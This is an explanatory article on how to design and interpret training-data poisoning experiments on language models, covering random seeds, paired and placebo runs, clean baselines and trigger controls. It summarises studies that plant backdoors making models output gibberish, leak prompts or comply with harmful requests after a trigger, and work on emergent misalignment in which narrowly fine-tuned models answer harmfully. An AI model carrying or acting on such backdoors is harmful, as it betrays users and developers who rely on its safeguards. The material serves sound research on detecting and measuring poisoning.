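# Reproducibility and controlled comparison in training-data poisoning experiments

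## How a poisoning experiment is run

Data poisoning is the planting of examples in a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Large language models are vulnerable to it because developers take most of their training text from the public web, where anyone can post a page or edit an encyclopaedia article. To study the risk, researchers plant examples in one model's training data, train another model without them, and compare the two. The more alike the two training runs are in every other respect, the more confidently researchers can attribute a difference between the models to the planted examples.

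### Training a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. The model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, and training means adjusting them. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights.

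OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024, *OLMo*) released the data and training code along with the finished weights. They join all the training documents end to end, with a marker after each, and cut the result into chunks of 2,048 tokens. Each chunk is one training example, so a short document shares an example with its neighbours and a long one runs across several.

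The training program shuffles the chunks and groups them into batches of 2,048, or about 4 million tokens. For each batch, it measures how badly the model predicted each next token (the loss), calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves each one slightly. One such update is called an optimiser step. At OLMo's batch size, training on 100 billion tokens takes about 24,000 steps.

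A training run is one complete execution of training, from starting weights to final model, and usually has several stages. In pretraining, which uses nearly all the computing, the model learns to predict the next token on a huge and mostly unchecked collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set. To make a chatbot, developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers to users' requests. They may follow it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Post-training is the common name for everything after pretraining. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so that they can test the model at each stage.

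### Poison and its measures

Poison means training examples planted to change a model's behaviour. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that should appear only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular text or pattern. On all other inputs, the model should behave as it would have without the poison. Some poison has no trigger and is meant to change the model's behaviour for every user.

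The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. ASR can depend heavily on how researchers count successes, so two ASRs are comparable only if they were counted in the same way. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, draw 32 answers to each test prompt and count the prompt as a success if at least one answer shows the behaviour, reasoning that an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to work. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of showing the behaviour, this rule would give an ASR of about 81%, while drawing one answer per prompt would give 5%.

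The amount of poison can be given as a poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples, or as a poison rate, which is their share of all the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, in the training data of models of different sizes, so each model's data contained 420,000 poisoned tokens. The poison rate was 0.00016% for their 13B model, which trained on about 260 billion tokens, and more than twenty times as high, at 0.0035%, for a 600M model trained on about 12 billion. When the dataset grows, a researcher therefore has to add poisoned examples to keep the rate fixed, because a fixed count becomes a smaller share of the data.

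### Where chance enters

Random choices in a training program come from a random-number generator, which turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the main places where chance enters ordinary training, and a poisoning experiment on a language model has a couple more:

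- Before the first step, the program draws the starting weights at random.
- Shuffling settles the data order, the sequence in which training examples reach the model, including which of them share a batch.
- Dropout, where developers use it, switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step.
- Researchers often choose or generate the poisoned texts partly at random and scatter them at random positions in the data.
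- The chips that do the arithmetic round their results, and many calculations running in parallel may not combine in the same order twice.
- In testing, the program usually draws each answer at random from the model's predicted probabilities, so the same model can show a behaviour on one attempt and not on the next.

Dropout matters less than it once did. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a trend towards omitting it from the largest pretraining runs.

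Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, sort the sources of chance in training into algorithmic factors, such as random starting weights and shuffling, and implementation factors, which come from the hardware and software. Fixing the seeds controls the algorithmic factors but not all of the implementation factors. In tests reported in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on graphics processors (GPUs) diverged within 100 steps even though everything else about the training was the same.

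A researcher can reduce the noise from sampling answers with little extra compute, by drawing more answers from the same model. But averaging out the effects of starting weights, data order or the placement of the poison requires training more models.

### One experiment from start to finish

Zhang, Rando and colleagues asked whether poison in the pretraining data alone could still affect a chatbot after clean post-training. Their paper, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (October 2024), is an early result. They say earlier research on poisoning large language models had focused on the post-training stages because pretraining is so expensive.

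The team used OLMo's code to train models of five sizes from scratch (604M, 1B, 2B, 4B and 7B parameters). The 1B and 7B designs are OLMo's own, and the team made the other three by changing the number and width of the layers. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma, the OLMo dataset, which is about 5% of a full OLMo run. Apart from the shorter schedule, the team kept OLMo's settings. Because every model trained on the same number of tokens, the sizes were not equally well trained. The smallest model received about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14, compared with a common rule of thumb of 20.

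They inserted poison into this data at random positions, at a rate of 0.1% of tokens. They tried four planted behaviours, each in separate runs. Three were backdoors: answering with gibberish, repeating the prompt (which could expose confidential instructions), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one side of certain comparisons, such as one brand over another or a false fact over a true one. The poison was written as conversations, but in layouts different from the one used later in post-training, since a real attacker would not know that layout.

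The team then put all models through SFT and DPO on the same public, unpoisoned conversation datasets. For comparison, they put unpoisoned models of each size through the same post-training. They called an attack persistent if it had a measurable effect after post-training, relative to these unpoisoned models.

The gibberish backdoor gave the clearest result. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if a separate language model gave it a perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, above 100. Roughly, that means the scoring model gave the average token less than a 1% chance. Even after post-training, poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Their output without the trigger had perplexity indistinguishable from that of the clean models.

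The preference attack also persisted. The team compared the probabilities that the model gave to two fixed answers, which avoids the randomness of sampling answers. They reported how much more often poisoned models favoured the planted side than clean models did, because a clean model may already favour one side on printers or mountains.

The experiment on the backdoor that repeats the prompt compared poisoned models given their trigger with clean models given a hand-written request for the same information. The trigger extracted less than the hand-written request at 604M and more at the larger sizes. This comparison is a sensible way to test whether the backdoor gives an attacker anything new, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the poison, because the two groups of models differ in their prompts as well as their training data.

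The attack on harmful requests failed. Poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones. In the ICLR version of their paper, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models had never reliably produced the behaviour, even before any safety training. In the first version, they had concluded that safety fine-tuning overwrote the backdoor. Comparing models only after post-training cannot distinguish a backdoor that training removed from one that never formed, which is a good reason to test earlier checkpoints too.

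Zhang and colleagues then lowered the poison rate in steps. Because of the cost, they did this only for the gibberish attack, but they pretrained models of all five sizes from scratch at every rate. The token counts below follow from the 100-billion-token budget and OLMo's batch size.

| Poison rate | Poisoned tokens in total | Average per batch | Outcome after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 4,200 | up to 100% gibberish with the trigger |
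| 0.01% | 10 million | about 420 | similar to 0.1% at all sizes |
| 0.001% | 1 million | about 42 | still clearly effective |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | about 4 | below the lowest rate with a clear effect |

The attack still worked at 0.001%, or one token in every hundred thousand. The threshold lies somewhere between the last two rows, but the experiment cannot locate it more precisely because the rates tested differ by a factor of ten.

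Parts of the design limit how far the results generalise. The clean 7B model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo of that size. Zhang and colleagues consider their models reasonable approximations of fully trained ones. That seems fair for a behaviour as simple as producing gibberish, but more doubtful for one that needs coherent answers. The five model sizes all scored between 47% and 51%, so the experiment was a weak test of whether more capable models are easier to poison. The team saw that pattern for the backdoor that repeats the prompt but no clear pattern for the others, which they suggested might be due to the short training.

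They also report no repeat runs with other seeds. They planned to release 105 checkpoints, enough for one per combination of seven poison settings, five model sizes and three training stages, which suggests a single poisoned run per setting and size. Repeating every run once would have doubled the computation, which was roughly 1.75 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Souly and colleagues later repeated the gibberish attack on models of up to 13B parameters, and Hu and colleagues adapted the approach to models that run commands on a computer.

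### Two models differ anyway

If a poisoned model answers some test questions differently from its clean counterpart, part of that difference would probably have been there without any poison. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier twice with the same random choices, but in the second run they changed one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest change the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the two models' accuracies were more than ten percentage points apart. Both ended near 90%, but they were still different models. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with other weights, the final scores varied about as much as if they had changed all the random choices at once.

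That was a small network from 2021, but later work found similar results. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, though the effect shrinks quickly if the disturbance comes later. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained language models of up to 410M parameters with new seeds and found mostly steady overall accuracy but only moderate agreement on individual answers. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), changing only the starting weights or only the data order made the loss vary nearly as much as changing both.

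Adding poison disturbs training far more than changing one bit does. The planted text alters the updates in every batch where it appears, as harmless text in the same places would. The runs with and without poison then diverge, and their final models will disagree on some inputs unrelated to the planted behaviour.

Variation between random seeds hardly matters for the gibberish backdoor at 0.1%, because reseeding a clean run would not plausibly produce a model that writes normally until one particular trigger appears. It matters more for a modest shift in preferences, a trend across five model sizes with one model at each, or an effect close to the lowest poisoning rate that works. In these cases, one poisoned model and one clean model would probably differ somewhat even if the poison had no effect.

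## What it means to say the poison caused a behaviour

To say that poison caused a behaviour is to compare what happened with what would have happened in the same training run without the poison. Researchers can come close to observing both. But "the same run" can reasonably mean two things, and "without the poison" doesn't specify what should replace the poison.

### One run or the average of many

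Let Y stand for the behaviour that the researchers measure, such as an ASR or an error rate, and let s stand for all the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the data order. Y(poison, s) is the behaviour of the model that results from training with the poison under choices s. Y(clean, s) is the behaviour under the same choices without it. The effect of the poison in that run is

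Δ(s) = Y(poison, s) − Y(clean, s)

and the average effect is the mean of Δ(s) over many values of s.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) uses a definition of this kind for experiments planted in pretraining data. The definition comes from statistics, where Y(poison, s) and Y(clean, s) are called potential outcomes. In medicine, only one of the two can be observed for each patient, who either takes the drug or does not. Training is unusual because researchers can, at least in principle, observe both by repeating the run and changing only whether the data is poisoned.

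A developer who finds a fault in a finished model and suspects one data source wants Δ(s) for the run that produced that model. Someone assessing the danger of a type of attack wants the average over seeds, because an attacker who posts poisoned pages does not know which seed any developer will use.

The average effect across seeds can differ from the effect Δ(s) for every individual seed. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) examines whether training breaks down when the data contain noise. A run counts as broken if its loss stays well above its earlier minimum for at least 600 steps in a row. Of four runs that differed only in their seed, two broke down and two did not. If none of the four would have broken down on clean data, Δ(s) is 1 for two of these seeds and 0 for the other two, so the average is 0.5.

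When an outcome is measured on a scale, even the direction of the effect can depend on the seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) makes a comparison of this form, though it does not study poisoning. It tested whether a preliminary stage of training on synthetic data helps a 3B model, taking the difference within each of three seeds. On a test of verbatim retrieval, the preliminary stage lowered the loss in two seeds, by a reported average of 0.033, and raised it by 0.014 in the third. A team that had run only the third seed could have correctly reported that the stage made its model slightly worse on this test, but would have been wrong to conclude that it generally does so.

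### The argument from a paired run

Paired runs are an attempt to observe Δ(s) directly. The argument that they prove causation has five premises:

1. Both runs start from the same weights.
2. The training slots come in the same order in both runs, and all other random choices during training are the same too.
3. Outside the slots that hold poison in one of the runs, the data are identical.
4. The arithmetic is the same, so that the same weights and the same batch always give the same update.
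5. The researchers test both models in the same way, including any random draws.

Given the first four premises, a second run with no changed slots would reproduce the first exactly. The clean and poisoned runs differ only in the contents of some slots, so any difference between the finished models must come from that substitution. By the fifth premise, the same holds for any difference in their test results. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) relies on this argument when it attributes differences between clean and poisoned models trained on DNA sequences "solely to the substitution".

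The reasoning is valid. The fourth premise is the most likely to fail, because large training runs spread over many chips often do not repeat exactly. Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion is only about the effect of substituting poisoned examples for ordinary ones, whereas researchers usually want to say something about the poison's content. Replacing some ordinary examples changes the later updates whatever the new examples contain.

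This would hardly matter if swapping a few harmless examples left the finished model almost unchanged. Whether it does is an empirical question.

### How far a tiny change can spread

In 2021, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of a small image classifier, each with one bit changed in one starting weight. On average, two of these copies disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness was varied at once. A small language model of a type no longer in use showed a similar pattern, with 17.7% disagreement after single-bit changes and 17.4% with everything varied. In linear models, which have no hidden layers, a single-bit change altered no test predictions, but adding one hidden layer made the models sensitive to it again.

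Kwok and colleagues copied a partly trained network, disturbed one copy, and then trained both copies with identical data and random choices. One of their disturbances imitated an extra training step on a random batch of ordinary data, scaled down to a chosen size, which is closer to a changed training example than a changed bit is. To see how far apart the two networks ended up, they blended the final weights in different proportions and checked whether the blends had a higher loss than the networks themselves. A large rise means that training has led the two networks to separate solutions.

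At the very start of training, a disturbance about 0.01% of the size of the starting weights produced a large rise. The same disturbance had far less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and at the halfway point only disturbances of about 10% had any effect of this kind. These figures come from an image classifier, but they bear directly on the paired argument because the disturbance contained only ordinary data.

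Training is most sensitive to disturbance early on. Researchers often scatter the poison over the whole dataset, so it can disturb training during this early period and keep disturbing it until the end. Even one replaced example in a batch of 2,048 supplies about 0.05% of the signal for that batch's update, which changes nearly every weight in the model.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, made two copies of checkpoints from a 77M-parameter language model, changed the weights of one copy by a nominal 10⁻⁵, and trained both on the same batches. Within 200 steps of the checkpoint at step 2,000, the two copies disagreed about the most probable next token 35.7% of the time and answered 16.2% of benchmark questions differently. When each copy wrote text by always choosing its most probable token, only 0.8% of the texts were identical.

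The loss on held-out data hardly differed between the copies, and one benchmark shows how differences in individual answers can cancel out in an overall score. The copies gave different answers to 28 of its 200 questions, yet both scored 56.0%. Each question has two options, so 14 answers must have changed from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. Such changes may not cancel out in a test of one narrow behaviour on a few dozen prompts.

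The timing of the change also mattered here, though the pattern was less clear than in the image classifier. A change of the same size at step 4,000 altered none of the 200 answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other seeds, they again found sensitive and stable checkpoints, but at different steps. The sensitive checkpoints came well after the start, between steps 1,500 and 3,500 of a 5,000-step run. This does not necessarily contradict Kwok and colleagues, since two networks can count as the same solution on their measure and still disagree on many inputs where the choice between answers is close.

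Larger models that have already had a lot of training seem steadier. When Liu and colleagues continued the training of a released 1.5B OLMo model, small changes led to disagreement on only about 2.3% of next tokens and between 0.2% and 1.5% of benchmark answers, though about a third of the generated texts still differed. Kwok and colleagues also found pretrained networks far more stable than freshly initialised ones, but for some language tasks, including fine-tuning OLMo on mathematics problems, longer pretraining made the fine-tuning less stable. An experimenter who poisons only the fine-tuning data can expect less drift than one who poisons pretraining, but may still see some.

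Replacing a few examples with harmless ones gives a different model, and individual answers may differ greatly in a small language model trained from scratch. The paired argument still shows that the substitution caused the difference, but not that the poison's content did.

### The placebo run

A placebo run fills the gap. The researcher keeps everything as in the poisoned run but puts different harmless data in the slots that held the poison. The observed effect then splits into two parts:

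Y(poison, s) − Y(clean, s) = [Y(poison, s) − Y(placebo, s)] + [Y(placebo, s) − Y(clean, s)]

The second bracket is the effect of a harmless swap. With a single placebo, the first bracket can't be read as the effect of the content. The poisoned and placebo runs also have different data in some slots, so they diverge from each other just as each diverges from the clean run.

It is better to run several placebos, each with different harmless content, and measure how much their results vary. Suppose the clean model makes errors on 5% of questions and the poisoned one on 6%. If ten placebo runs all fall between 4.9% and 5.1%, the content of the poison probably caused the extra errors. If they range from 4% to 6.5%, the poisoned model's result is within the range that harmless changes produce, and comparing it with the clean model shows only that changing the data changes the model.

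Bordt and Pawelczyk describe a data change of the right type for a placebo. One of ten experiments that share a single training run replaced 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the training data, with tokens from the same shuffled collection that the model would not otherwise have reached. Another research group designed this experiment, and Bordt and Pawelczyk document it without giving results. It could not serve as a placebo for the poison because the poison was in the same run. A usable placebo needs its own run, which is presumably why researchers so often omit the placebo.

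Bordt and Pawelczyk also point out that replacements like these are fairly benign, since reshuffling the data could have brought the same tokens into the run. If the replacement data comes from the same source as the rest, a placebo run is another clean run with slightly different examples. A researcher who trains clean and poisoned models with many seeds is therefore already measuring how much harmless changes matter, and chance differences between runs tend to average out in an estimate of the average effect. Placebos are most useful for questions about one particular run.

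Poisoned examples may differ from the rest of the training data in ways unrelated to what they are meant to teach. For example, they may be written as conversations in a dataset made mostly of web pages, or contain characters that rarely occur elsewhere. These features could themselves cause the behaviour, and running more seeds won't rule that out. Neither will a placebo of ordinary web text, because it lacks the same features. A researcher needs a placebo that shares them but leaves out the intended lesson.

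### Outputs too specific to be chance

A placebo is unnecessary when the poison teaches a model to answer a trigger with one exact, long and arbitrary output, and the model does so. Chance drift is not a serious explanation, because the details of that output appeared only in the poison and not in the rest of the training data. Harmless examples could have changed the course of training without supplying those details.

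Koilakos and colleagues found that, in their 100-million-parameter model, each of three backdoors produced its planted DNA sequence on all 50 test prompts that placed the trigger after real genetic material. The clean model continued the same prompts with plausible DNA. They also fine-tuned a 7B model and counted a success only if all 520 letters of the output matched the planted sequence. The success rate was 0% before this fine-tuning and still 0% when about 520 of the 50,000 fine-tuning sequences were poisoned. It rose to 11.8% with 860 poisoned sequences and to 76.0% with 1,720. No output met the criterion at any dose when the prompt contained neither the trigger nor anything resembling it.

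Length alone does not make an output specific to the poison, because a faulty language model can fall into monotonous repetition without anyone having planted it. Some of the planted sequences were monotonous in this way. A model that got each letter right 90% of the time would complete 520 letters correctly less than once in 10²³ attempts if the letters were independent, but they are not. Koilakos and colleagues rightly regard the results with a more structured sequence as the cleanest evidence, because one cannot imagine an unpoisoned model drifting into a particular arbitrary pattern only after a particular trigger.

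Less exact outcomes can also be safe from this worry if they never occur in clean runs. In the work on noisy data described above, the researchers trained 20 clean models with different seeds at each model size, and none broke down. This showed that ordinary variation in training rarely if ever causes a breakdown, so it was reasonable to attribute the breakdowns to the noise.

Even an exact output puts only the existence of the backdoor beyond doubt. How often the backdoor fires varies by degree. In the fine-tuning experiment, the success rate was 76.0% at one dose and 88.0% at the next, a difference that could reflect the dose, chance differences between the two training runs, or both. The rate kept rising over four further doses, which makes the dose the more plausible explanation. Two rates alone would be much weaker evidence.

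### Small shifts

Graded outcomes are hard to attribute to the poison because clean models also show them to varying degrees. In the DNA study, two of the three backdoors worked in the larger of the two pretrained models, which has 800 million parameters. For these two, poisoning raised the median probability of the first planted token after the trigger from less than 0.1% to more than 99%. For the third, the probability rose from about 0.14% to 0.21%. Although this is a relative increase of about 50%, the probability remained close to the rate at which this token follows the end of the trigger in natural DNA, about 0.16%, and the model never produced the planted sequence above the noise level. Koilakos and colleagues conclude that the third backdoor did not form. Placebo runs could help to show whether the small increase came from the poison or from drift.

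The same failed backdoor shows why a significance test on one pair of models does not solve the problem. Koilakos and colleagues tested whether the clean and poisoned models gave systematically different perplexities to the same prompts. For this backdoor, on prompts without the trigger, the p-value was 0.004. If neither model tended to score these prompts higher than the other, a difference at least this consistent would turn up about four times in a thousand. The result is less surprising as one of six such comparisons, and the other five gave p-values above 0.1. Even if the difference is real, the test treats only the prompts as a sample. It can therefore show that these two models would differ on further prompts, as one should expect after two runs with different data. It does not show whether another harmless filling would also have produced such a difference.

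It is also hard to tell whether poison does wider damage, because any change to the training data may shift a model's scores. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared a 1.5B model, in which ten experiments had together changed 1.8% of the training data, with a baseline that shared its starting weights and all other batches. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, the baseline scored 55.51% and the modified model 55.15%. This net difference of 36 questions may be due to what the experiments added, or it may be no larger than any change to 1.8% of the data would have caused, so the figures don't show that the experiments made the model worse. They do support the conclusion that any overall harm was small, which is enough for Bordt and Pawelczyk's purpose of showing that such experiments leave a model usable.

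### Which feature of the data matters

After ruling out chance, a researcher may still not know which feature of the planted examples changed the model. To test a suspected feature, the researcher can use a control that matches the poison in every other respect. If the effect disappears, that feature was necessary for it, at least in combination with the others.

The failed DNA backdoor was an unplanned control of this kind. It had the same planted output as one of the successful backdoors in the same model, and the researchers inserted both in the same way, but the triggers were different. So inserting that output into the training data was not enough to produce the behaviour, and something about the trigger mattered. Koilakos and colleagues traced the failure to the trigger's last token, one of the most common in the data. During training, that token appeared about 31 million times in natural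 sequences and roughly 27,000 times before the planted output, so the ordinary continuations outweighed the planted one. Because the two triggers also differ in length and in other ways, the team needed these counts, and further tests on individual tokens, to support the explanation.

Jan Betley and colleagues used planned controls in their 2025 work on emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow task begins to behave harmfully on unrelated ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they fine-tuned chat models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

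A comparison with the same models before fine-tuning could not have explained this, because any fine-tuning might degrade a model's good behaviour, and so might training only on code. Betley and colleagues therefore fine-tuned further models on two other datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code framed as serving an educational purpose.

| Fine-tuning data | Is the code insecure? | Does the framing give a harmless reason? | Harmful answers to general questions |
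|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | yes | no | yes |
| Secure code | no | no reason needed | did not arise |
| Insecure code for teaching | yes | yes | did not arise |

The secure-code control rules out both fine-tuning in general and training on code in general as the cause, so the behaviour that spread to the general questions depended on the security flaws. The educational control shows that the flaws alone were not sufficient. Only the harmful dataset contained insecure code with no innocent explanation. A placebo run on other harmless text could have shown that the content of the fine-tuning data mattered, but it could not have narrowed the cause down this far.

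The controls fit the explanation that the models learned something general about ill intent from seeing users receive flawed code they had not asked for. They do not establish it, because the educational framing changes two things at once. It makes the flawed code innocent, and it adds wording that a model could learn to associate with flawed answers. The model might have picked up the same bad tendency but tied it to the educational wording, as a backdoor ties a behaviour to a trigger. General questions without that wording would then not bring it out. A researcher could check by adding the educational framing to the test questions. If harmful answers then appeared, the framing used in training would have hidden the effect rather than prevented it.

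## Choosing the clean baseline

A clean baseline is a model trained without the poison. Researchers can remove the poisoned examples or replace them with clean ones. If they only remove them, the clean dataset is smaller than the poisoned one, so the clean run has either fewer optimiser steps or more passes over the data. Researchers have to decide which quantities the two runs will share, because the runs usually can't share all of them.

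### What to hold constant

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on 9,500 clean and 500 poisoned examples, going through the data three times in batches of 100, for a total of 300 steps. She could make the clean baseline by deleting the poisoned examples, which keeps the clean data the same but shortens the run to 285 steps. Or she could replace them with 500 more clean examples, which keeps the total number of examples and steps the same but gives the baseline more clean data.

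Fifteen steps will rarely matter. The problem grows when a researcher enlarges the dataset to 100,000 examples to test whether extra clean data weakens the attack.

| Design | Poison count | Poison rate | Passes | Optimiser steps | Average uses of each poisoned example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10,000 examples | 500 | 5% | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| 100,000 examples, same count and passes | 500 | 0.5% | 3 | 3,000 | 3 |
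| 100,000 examples, same count and steps | 500 | 0.5% | 0.3 | 300 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 examples, same rate and passes | 5,000 | 5% | 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

If a researcher makes the dataset ten times larger by adding clean data, but keeps the same 500 poisoned examples, batch size and three passes, the run has ten times as many steps. A change in the attack success rate could then come from the clean data or from the longer training. Stopping after 300 steps rules out longer training as the cause, but by then the model has trained on only about 150 of the 500 poisoned examples. She could instead use batches of 1,000, which gives 300 steps in three full passes, but then each update averages over ten times as many examples. Developers also often lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, gradually over the planned length of a run, so a longer run has a different schedule.

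In pretraining the choice is simpler, because the model usually goes through the data once and the number of tokens determines the number of steps. The 420,000 poisoned tokens in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents would fill only about a tenth of one OLMo batch. Whether they are added to the clean data or replace some of it barely changes the number of tokens or steps, although adding them can shift the position of all later data.

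The better design depends on the research question. An attacker who posts pages on the web adds to whatever a developer collects, which is a reason to keep the clean data fixed. But a developer with a set training budget will train on the same number of tokens with or without the poison, so the poison displaces some of the clean data.

### The same requests with their original answers

Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, offer an early example of keeping the total number of training examples fixed. They wanted to make chat models mention a brand name in their answers, or refuse harmless requests with plausible reasons. Their fine-tuning data had 52,000 requests with answers written by GPT-4. They drew a random pool of 5,200 of these requests and used GPT-3.5-turbo to write the poisoned answers. In each run they used poisoned answers for part of the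 pool and the original answers for the rest.

The poison rate ranged from 1% to 10%, but every run trained on the same 52,000 requests for three passes, or about 1,220 steps, and only the answers differed. A difference between a clean and a poisoned model therefore can't come from the length of training or the topics of the requests.

But GPT-4 wrote the clean answers and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the poisoned ones, so the answers differed in more than their planted content. This hardly threatens the finding that poisoned models mentioned the brand more often. It matters more when Shu and colleagues compare the general quality of the models' writing, since some of the difference could come from imitating a different model's writing. A tighter control would use GPT-3.5-turbo's ordinary answers to the same requests. The team also tried a cruder brand attack that inserted a fixed phrase into GPT-4's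 answers and left the rest unchanged. This avoids the problem, but it had a weaker effect on the models.

### Separating poison count from poison rate

When every run uses the same amount of data, as in the pretraining experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data change together. To separate the two, researchers have to vary the dataset size. Souly and colleagues did this in October 2025, with much larger pretraining runs than earlier poisoning studies used.

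They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, which gave 24 configurations. They trained each configuration with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

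| Model size | Approximate training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600M | 6B, 12B or 24B | 0.0070%, 0.0035% or 0.0018% |
| 2B | 20B, 40B or 80B | 0.0021%, 0.0011% or 0.0005% |
| 7B | 140B | 0.0003% |
| 13B | 260B | 0.00016% |

If an attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned documents, 250 of them should have less effect in a larger dataset, but if it depends on their number, the effect should be about the same at every dataset size.

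The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuation. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the rise was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size.

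In the smallest dataset, 100 poisoned documents made up about 0.0028% of the tokens and did not produce a backdoor. In the largest, 250 poisoned documents produced one at about a seventeenth of that share, so a fixed threshold for the poisoned share of tokens cannot explain both results.

However, the largest datasets also went to the largest models. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so their greater ability could have made up for the dilution. The extra runs at 600M and 2B avoid this problem by changing the amount of data while keeping the model the same, but they cover only a fourfold range. Souly and colleagues also report that the link between poison count and success was less consistent in smaller models, which provide this cleaner test. The evidence is therefore strongest for the practical claim that the required count stays about the same when developers enlarge the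 model and its data together. It is weaker for the claim that the amount of clean data has no effect of its own.

### Four cells

All 24 configurations contained poison, and Souly and colleagues do not describe training an unpoisoned model from scratch for comparison. The main control was the poisoned model itself, tested without the trigger. This control takes little compute, and it removes run-to-run variance from the comparison because both sets of answers come from the same weights. The comparison shows that the trigger changes the model's output.

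Comparing a poisoned model's outputs with and without the trigger does not show that the poison made the model sensitive to the trigger, since an odd string might disturb an unpoisoned model too. This is not a serious worry for the gibberish attack, because the trigger did not set off the behaviour in models trained with 100 poisoned documents when they were given the same test. The string alone is therefore not enough to cause the behaviour, and these models serve as a rough substitute for a clean baseline.

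Comparing a poisoned model's results with and without the trigger cannot show whether the poison did wider damage. If the poison raised the model's perplexity by 10 on all text, the rise would appear in both results and cancel out when one was subtracted from the other. Detecting it would require a comparison with a clean model.

The fuller design tests a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger. If Y is the rate of the planted behaviour, the effect of interest is

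[Y(poisoned, trigger) − Y(poisoned, no trigger)] − [Y(clean, trigger) − Y(clean, no trigger)]

If the trigger raises the rate from 4% to 30% in the poisoned model and from 2% to 5% in the clean one, the poison has added 23 percentage points to the trigger's effect. The remaining 3 points are the trigger's effect on a model that was not trained on it. The four rates are still worth examining separately, because each rules out a different explanation.

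| Model and input | Expected result if there is a backdoor | Explanation that this result excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, trigger | behaviour appears | the poison had no effect on triggered inputs |
| Poisoned model, no trigger | behaviour stays rare | the poison taught the behaviour for all inputs |
| Clean model, trigger | behaviour stays rare | the trigger provokes the behaviour in any model |
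| Clean model, no trigger | behaviour stays rare | the behaviour is common anyway, or the scoring counts ordinary answers |
| Poisoned model, near-trigger | behaviour stays rare | the model reacts to any input that resembles the trigger |

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, tried to give a model a preference for owls that would appear only when a certain first name was in the prompt. Even before their fine-tuning, the model called the owl its favourite animal at different rates for different names. The researchers therefore needed the rates for both the trigger name and other names, before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the average rise for the other names from the rise for the trigger name. In one version of the experiment, the result was 49.8 percentage points.

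The last row of the table covers near-triggers, strings that resemble the trigger but differ from it. Ordinary prompts are an easier test because they contain nothing unusual. A model that produced gibberish after every strange string would respond to them normally without having a backdoor tied to one trigger. Souly and colleagues describe testing their 72 models only with and without the trigger, so their results don't show how precisely the models recognised it.

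### Matched refusals in fine-tuning

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues tested near-triggers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The poison consisted of harmful requests with the trigger, paired with compliant answers. The rest of the training data consisted of harmless requests with answers and harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. The team always used equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger.

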